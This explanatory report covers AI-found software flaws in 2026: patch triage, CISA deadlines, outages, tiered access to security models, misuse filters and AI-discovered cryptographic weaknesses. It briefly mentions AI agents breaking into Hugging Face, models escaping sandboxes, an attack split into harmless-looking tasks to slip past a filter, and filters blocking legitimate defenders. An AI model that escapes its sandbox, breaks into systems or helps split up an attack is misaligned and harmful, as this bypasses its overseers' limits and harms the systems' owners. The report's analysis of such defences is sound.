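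Attackers will never exploit most of the 2,400 flaws in the backlog. If they eventually exploit 1.4% of all flaws, about six of each month's 400 are dangerous, or 67 a year. A team that chose its 200 patches a month at random would fix half of the dangerous flaws and leave about 34 in the backlog after a year. If it could recognise the six, it could fix them with 3% of its monthly capacity and take its time over the rest.

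The example exaggerates the work in one way, because not every flaw needs its own patching job. A single Windows update can fix dozens of flaws, and a company can ignore flaws in products it doesn't use. FIRST advises organisations to plan around the number of different products they run more than the number of bugs. In June it raised its forecast to 66,000 CVEs and told software makers to expect roughly double the work. But it expected the workload to stay steady for teams that patch live systems, because few of the new flaws would need urgent attention.

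That prediction has held up badly. The CVE total passed 66,000 in September. VulnCheck added 495 entries to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of the year, and the total for the year reached 1,363 by mid-November. The monthly average rose from about 80 to more than 190, although the exploited share stayed near 1.4%. VulnCheck may have become better at noticing attacks, but only a large improvement would explain the whole increase.

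### Finding the six

Lists of exploited flaws are the most reliable guide, but they include a flaw only after somebody has attacked it. To act earlier, teams need predictions. The best-known source is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, which estimates each day how likely a flaw is to be attacked in the next 30 days, as TensorFeed explains. A team can combine this estimate with what it knows about its own network, such as whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet.

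A predictor that flags 90% of the dangerous flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag about five of the six dangerous flaws each month, along with 20 harmless ones. Four fifths of its warnings would be false. That would be too many for an intrusion detector, but here a false alarm only means installing a fix earlier than necessary, and the team can easily install 25 fixes a month. The misses matter more, because about seven dangerous flaws a year would go to the back of a year-long queue.

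Some misses come from the 30-day window. In VulnCheck's study, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, so a flaw can correctly get a low score in its first month and be attacked in its third. The team therefore has to keep rechecking the scores of all the flaws in its backlog, not just the new ones.

Predictions based on published exploit code can also come too late. Such code is a strong sign that attacks will follow, but Cornelißen reports that CrowdStrike found 88% of attacks using a public proof of concept began within 48 hours of its publication. In those cases, a team that raises a flaw's priority when the code appears has at most two days to install the patch before attacks begin.

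Past attacks may also become less useful for predicting new ones as AI makes exploits easier to write. Drupal's developers rated their installer flaw as complex to exploit, so a ranking that puts easily exploited flaws first would have moved it down, but attackers used it within about a day of the fix. Scoring flaws one at a time also misses the risk of attackers combining them. The Next Web describes attackers who chained two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, then stole passwords and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Neither flaw was on CISA's list at the time.

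Bressers told The Register, "We don't have a security problem anymore. We have a data problem now." He is right that choosing patches well would help more than working faster, but even with a perfect list, someone still has to install them.

### CISA's three-day rule

CISA's June directive puts this kind of sorting into practice for federal agencies. Its shortest deadline is three days, down from the 14-day window that TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* describes. The longest lets an agency leave a flaw until the machine's next major upgrade.

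At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade, CyberScoop reports. With those shares, the team in the example would have four urgent fixes a month, 240 that could wait and 156 in between. It has the capacity to install 200, so it could install all 160 that couldn't wait. The backlog would remain until the next upgrade, which would clear much of it at once. This depends on the team sorting the flaws correctly and on the upgrades happening.

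For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. Under CISA's guidance, as summarised by Inside Privacy, they should save the contents of the machine's memory before installing the fix, because switching the machine off destroys that evidence. They should have a full report within 72 hours. The same few people may have to both investigate and patch.

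Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws and now works at the security firm runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, chose the same date for suppliers to adopt matching rules.

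### The outages of November 2026

A patch can break the system it is meant to protect. If one patch in 1,000 causes a serious failure, a team that installs 200 a month will have such a failure about every five months. If the team doubles its pace to keep up, it will have one about every two and a half months. Testing catches some of these failures but takes time, so a team in a hurry may also test less, which would raise the failure rate per patch.

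A series of outages in November 2026 led many people to suspect that this was already happening on a large scale.

| Date | What failed | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November (reports differ) | Microsoft 365, including email | In part, a failure during a server upgrade |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration communications | Old technology |
| 16 November | Banking services, including at JPMorgan Chase | Unclear |
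| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified internal network | Maintenance related to PHP |
| 17 November | Some Apple services | Unclear |

The National Security Agency (NSA) case has the clearest link to patching. An official first told Skinner and Miller (*NSA Down*, 2026) that the network had suffered "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, then connected the outage to patching PHP, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency may have been patching the PHP flaws that Calif published in October, but that is a guess. CISA's three-day rule, in *BOD 26-04* (2026), doesn't apply to national security systems, so it was not the reason for any haste.

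The Microsoft outage had a related but different cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the company cited a failed server upgrade, and companies upgrade servers for many reasons besides security. The aviation failure did the most visible damage, stopping departures across the United States for about four hours, the longest nationwide halt since September 2001. Nextgov, which published DiMolfetta's article, blamed legacy technology, so the failure is a poor example of hasty patching, though old systems are often the hardest to update safely.

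Officials found no sign that an attack caused any of these outages. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had suggested on television that AI might be responsible, but he told Congress on 18 November that he was "98 percent confident" that foreign hackers were not responsible. Matishak's *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (2026) reports that Clayton told the same hearing that organisations were patching and upgrading faster and that the public should expect some disruption. His explanation is plausible in general, but officials have linked only the NSA outage to a patch, and five failures in a week could partly be coincidence. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) mentions layoffs as another possible reason why systems have become less resilient.

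Real attacks continued that same week. On 16 November, hackers planted malicious code on websites used by as many as 178 organisations, according to Skinner and Miller. An organisation that installs patches more slowly to avoid outages gives attackers like these more time.

A common compromise is to install an update on a few machines, wait to see whether they fail, and then update the rest. For most flaws, waiting a day or two adds little risk, but a team that waited that long with the Drupal flaw would still have had unpatched machines when the first known attacks began. A team can sometimes switch off the vulnerable feature while it tests the update, as Java users could with the fast decoder.

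Mullin also planned to ask companies to tell customers about large upgrades in advance, so that customers could prepare and would not mistake a failure for an attack. If the upgrade is a security patch, attackers can also use the notice to have their tools ready to compare the old version with the new one as soon as it is released.

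## Restricted access as an answer to dual use

If organisations can't install fixes quickly enough, AI companies can try to give them more time by keeping the strongest models away from attackers. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given their best security models to selected defenders first, which is the main answer to dual use tried so far.

### From Glasswing to access tiers

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. It added 150 more in June, including power, water and healthcare companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

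Anthropic wanted to release models of this class to everyone eventually. But in June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to stop attackers without also stopping defenders who ask for much the same things.

A week later, Anthropic released a model of this class, Fable 5, to the public. Some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology were blocked and passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic had apparently accepted less precise safeguards in exchange for stronger ones. In October, it described its public models' safeguards as conservative, saying they "block most cyber work".

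Defenders who need more can apply to a scheme that Anthropic started in April and divided into three tiers in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to intrusions, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
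| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, but people have to apply for Mythos 5.2. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws and less likely to escape its sandbox in tests.

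All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, so an approved freelance researcher can now use it with an ordinary paid subscription. In April, only selected organisations could use a model like this. Anthropic has therefore moved from restricting the model to restricting what each customer can do with it.

### GPT-6 Cyber and Patch the Planet

OpenAI took a similar approach. By the end of April it had limited its model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). In August it split its access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), a few days before the split OpenAI had delayed its next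 general model, Astra, because the model had reached "critical" hacking abilities in testing.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of Astra with extra security training. Daybreak Red customers need further approval to use it, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026) summarises OpenAI's test results. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them (55%). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 with the same set-up. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity.

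GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, the benchmark on which Mythos Preview had exploited 17% of the flaws. The companies may have run the test differently, so the exact gap means little. But a second company had clearly reached at least roughly the level that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in April.

OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet, a programme for repairing open-source software. Its partners include Trail of Bits, the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and Calif, the firm that found Java4Shell. TestingCatalog says the programme aims to move from finding bugs to getting fixes into the software. A related tool for OpenAI's coding agent checks findings, suggests repairs and generates patches.

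Patch the Planet gives maintainers experienced people as well as a model, which makes sense given what happened at curl. Curl's maintainers often had to rewrite the patches that came with Anthropic's scanner reports, but they praised AISLE, whose staff stayed involved. The drawback is that Patch the Planet needs experts, who are much scarcer than computing time.

### Identity checks and misuse filters

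To join Anthropic's lowest tier, an individual must provide a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also prove that they do red-team work. A testing firm can cite a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

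A criminal who steals an approved account can get past these checks, so customers also have to protect their logins. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.

Anthropic prohibits some uses for everyone, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Cycode, a security company in the programme, says Anthropic distinguishes dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, from work with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. Verification can unlock only the dual-use work.

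A misuse filter enforces these rules. This program, usually another AI model, checks requests and answers and blocks those that look like part of an attack. Such filters have the same base-rate problem as the intrusion detectors of the 1990s. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 security requests comes from an attacker, and that a filter blocks 95% of these and 5% of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 malicious ones and 4,995 legitimate ones, so 98% of the blocked requests are legitimate.

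Identity checks help because requests from verified customers are less likely to be malicious. If only 1 in 100,000 of these requests is malicious, an AI company can relax its filter for verified customers and let through very few additional attacks. But a filter that judges each request separately can still miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking tasks, as the spies who used Claude in 2025 did.

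To watch for misuse, Anthropic normally requires participants to let it store their data. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. Storing the data also creates a security risk, because the conversations may describe unfixed flaws that would be valuable to a thief.

Anthropic tested the tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks from the CyScenarioBench benchmark. The Hacker News reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for users outside the programme and 46 for those with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards. The tasks were probably mostly attack exercises, though, in which case the results don't show how often the safeguards block defenders' ordinary work.

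Other evidence suggests that defenders are blocked fairly often. Axios reported in August that many were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. In AppSec Santa's account, a researcher was blocked one morning and approved that afternoon, which is a minor inconvenience. Waiting more than two weeks for Red Team Access is more serious, especially during an emergency such as Java4Shell. Anthropic acknowledges that even approved users will have some permitted work blocked.

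Only organisations can join the tier that allows exploit writing, so the restriction on individuals is permanent. A freelance researcher can use the model to confirm a flaw but may not get help with a full exploit, even though a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw is serious. A criminal with a registered company and a convincing history might get more access than an honest amateur.

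### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model helps only if defenders use the delay to find software flaws, fix them and install the fixes before attackers have an equally good tool.

In June, Anthropic expected models with the abilities of Mythos Preview to become more common within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Intelligence agencies gave a similar timescale of months, not years, in a joint statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).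 Unlike the intelligence agencies, many of these companies sell security products.

A flaw takes 133 days to close if a maintainer takes the customary 90 days to release a fix and an organisation then takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's study, to install it everywhere. If attackers got an equivalent model at the start of December 2026, only flaws reported before about 22 July would be closed in time. If they got one in June 2027, the cutoff would be about 20 January. These dates are optimistic, since most organisations in Verizon's study never finished installing the fixes. By early November, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects.

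The most important deadline is the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Its developer can't check who uses it, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further. The best open-weight models are generally some months behind the leading closed ones. If the same gap held for security work, the head start would probably end within Anthropic's range.

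But the general lag doesn't reliably predict the lag in writing exploits, because that ability has improved in jumps. Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many of ExploitGym's flaws as Claude Opus 4.6, so an open model only one generation behind might write a tenth as many exploits. The difference in finding flaws seems smaller, since Opus 4.6 could already find real bugs in Firefox. Open models will probably catch up in finding flaws well before exploiting them, which would still help skilled attackers who can write the exploits themselves.

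Critics of restricted access also argue that small open models can already find many of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous, which would mean that withholding it gains little time. The evidence for this is weaker when the test tells the model where to look. Other teams found the FFmpeg flaw with their own AI tools, for example, but only after Anthropic had published it. A model that recognises a flaw in 20 selected lines might miss it in a million, or raise so many false alarms that nobody would notice the real flaw.

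This reply works better for some flaws than for others. If an attacker is looking for memory errors, a tool such as AddressSanitizer can automatically discard most of the false alarms. The attacker can also make up for a weaker model by running it more often. If each run has a tenth of the stronger model's chance of success, ten times as many runs will find the flaw about as often, and small models are cheap. Extra runs don't help if the model can't understand the flaw at all.

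Restricting the best models still leaves a lot of capability available. Otto found a WordPress flaw with two free models, and Forescout's researchers found 66 new flaws with publicly available models. Restricted access probably delays difficult exploits, such as those that chain several flaws together, more than it delays the discovery of ordinary flaws.

Identity checks don't stop models that attack without a malicious customer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Anthropic emphasizes that Mythos 5.2 has fewer sandbox escapes, which addresses the same danger.

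### Who gets access, and who checks the companies

Restricted access makes AI companies partly responsible for deciding who can defend themselves well. Axios called these companies cybersecurity's "kingmakers". A security firm that gets a new model months before its rivals has an advantage unrelated to the quality of its staff.

O’Shei (2026) raises a related objection in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*: large companies can handle the contracts and paperwork, but their products depend on open-source projects without security budgets. The volunteers who run those projects then receive the reports from other people's models.

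Anthropic offers open-source projects free scans, and in August it announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Maintainers can also apply for Defense Access as individuals. These measures address access to the models fairly well but do less about the shortage of people to judge the results, which was a bigger problem for curl.

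The AI companies also test their own products, decide how dangerous they are and choose who can use them. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" on its own scale, based on its own tests. A company might underrate a model's danger to sell it more widely. It might also exaggerate the danger, since a model too powerful for the public sounds impressive to investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both companies were preparing to sell shares in September, when OpenAI announced limits on Astra's strongest abilities.

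Mozilla, not OpenAI, rated the 81 Firefox flaws as high severity, which makes the claim about the model's skill more credible. The US government also seems to check models more than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the companies aren't the only judges of their models, but outsiders can't check the agency's standards either. The NSA also breaks codes and spies on foreign networks, so it has its own interest in what these models can do.

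### When the old flaws run out

Supporters of restricted access usually hope that the danger is temporary. In their view, AI is exposing decades of mistakes, and software will be much safer once developers have fixed them. Sceptics expect flaws to remain plentiful, in which case making them easier to find would permanently help attackers, who need only one.

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a large program has 5,000 flaws that current AI can find. Each month its developers fix 10% of those present and add 50 new ones by accident. After *n* months, the number left is

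500 + 4,500 × 0.9ⁿ

or about 1,770 after one year and 860 after two. It never falls below 500, because at that level the developers add as many flaws as they remove. In general, the number settles at the monthly additions divided by the share fixed each month. If better tools raised the share to 20%, it would settle at 250. But if developers also used AI to write twice as much code with the same rate of mistakes, it would go back to 500.

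Fixing individual flaws also hurts attackers more as flaws become scarcer. Suppose an attacker and a defender each find ten flaws at random in the same program, and the defender fixes all ten of theirs. If the program has only 20 flaws, the attacker loses five of their ten on average. If it has 10,000, the attacker will almost certainly lose none.

Real searches find the same flaws more often than random ones would, which favours defenders. AISLE and Hamza found the same OpenSSL flaw within 33 days of each other, curl's maintainers often get duplicate reports, and by VulnCheck's count Anthropic has marked more than 1,600 of its own findings as duplicates. If similar models tend to find the same flaws, a defender who searches first removes many that an attacker would have found. An attacker can respond by using a different model or searching in an unusual way.

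It is too early to tell whether the old flaws are running out. By November, the developers of BPF in the Linux kernel were fixing bugs faster than reports came in. But a few months after a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 of high severity. Some may have been in new code, but others were probably old flaws that the earlier search had missed. Each stronger model can make more flaws findable, so the 5,000 in the example could grow as well as shrink.

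Software that nobody updates is a separate problem, because a router running ten-year-old software keeps its flaws even after the maker fixes them in newer versions. If flaws become easy to find, defenders could eventually have the advantage in browsers and cloud services, which companies update for their users, while attackers could have the advantage against old equipment for many years.

### Flaws in a cryptographic standard

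The flaws described so far were all in particular programs. In December 2026, AI companies disclosed weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet.

Cryptography relies on problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but recovering the two numbers from 3,233 takes longer. Nobody has published a practical way to do this on ordinary computers when the product is hundreds of digits long. benwr (2026) explains in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that practically no one has proved that any such problem is hard. People trust these problems because many experts have tried to solve them and failed.

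If someone finds a shortcut for breaking a cryptographic method, every program that follows the standard correctly becomes vulnerable. Developers can't fix this by adding a missing check, because the code does what it should. They have to replace the method, and both ends of a connection have to support the new one. Someone who recorded encrypted messages years ago may also be able to read them, and no update can prevent that.

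Quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption, so governments and companies have been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected systems in use. Anthropic published both openly in July. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked only on a shortened version of the common cipher AES.

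In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at such attacks, unless it undermined all the hard problems at once. By October he was writing rather pessimistic posts about how far AI might outperform people at breaking ciphers. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) was more optimistic because cryptographers tend to build in large safety margins.

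On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice that day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements can be true if an attack is possible in principle but needs further work or more computing power than attackers have. VandeHei's account supports this reading, since he reports that the companies haven't cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

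The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that further work would be limited to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reports a government request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. One fear was that China might steal the work. The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so it is still uncertain exactly what the agency asked for.

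In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said that they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. The companies announced no pause, but they have restricted access to the findings, won't publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

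They also didn't name the affected algorithms. This makes it harder for attackers to repeat the work, but also prevents other cryptographers from checking the claims and leaves organisations unsure what to replace first. Coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication, but here the fix could take years, and the companies gave no date for publishing the details.

The day before, Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, had argued against slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a dangerous discovery. But she thinks people can trust a cryptographic system only after others have tried hard to break it, and that a few laboratories or one country can't keep a mathematical discovery to themselves. She co-founded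 a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without such a financial interest would agree that open testing is valuable.

Her argument is strong against a long pause, since a foreign laboratory could find the same shortcut while American companies weren't looking for it. But it doesn't address the fear that spies could steal an attack developed by a laboratory, and they may get it sooner than they could have discovered it themselves. Whether the research is worth that risk depends on how well the companies protect it and how quickly everyone else changes their encryption.

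Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They know the weaknesses and have plenty of money and engineers, but a hospital or water company with old equipment will probably need much longer.
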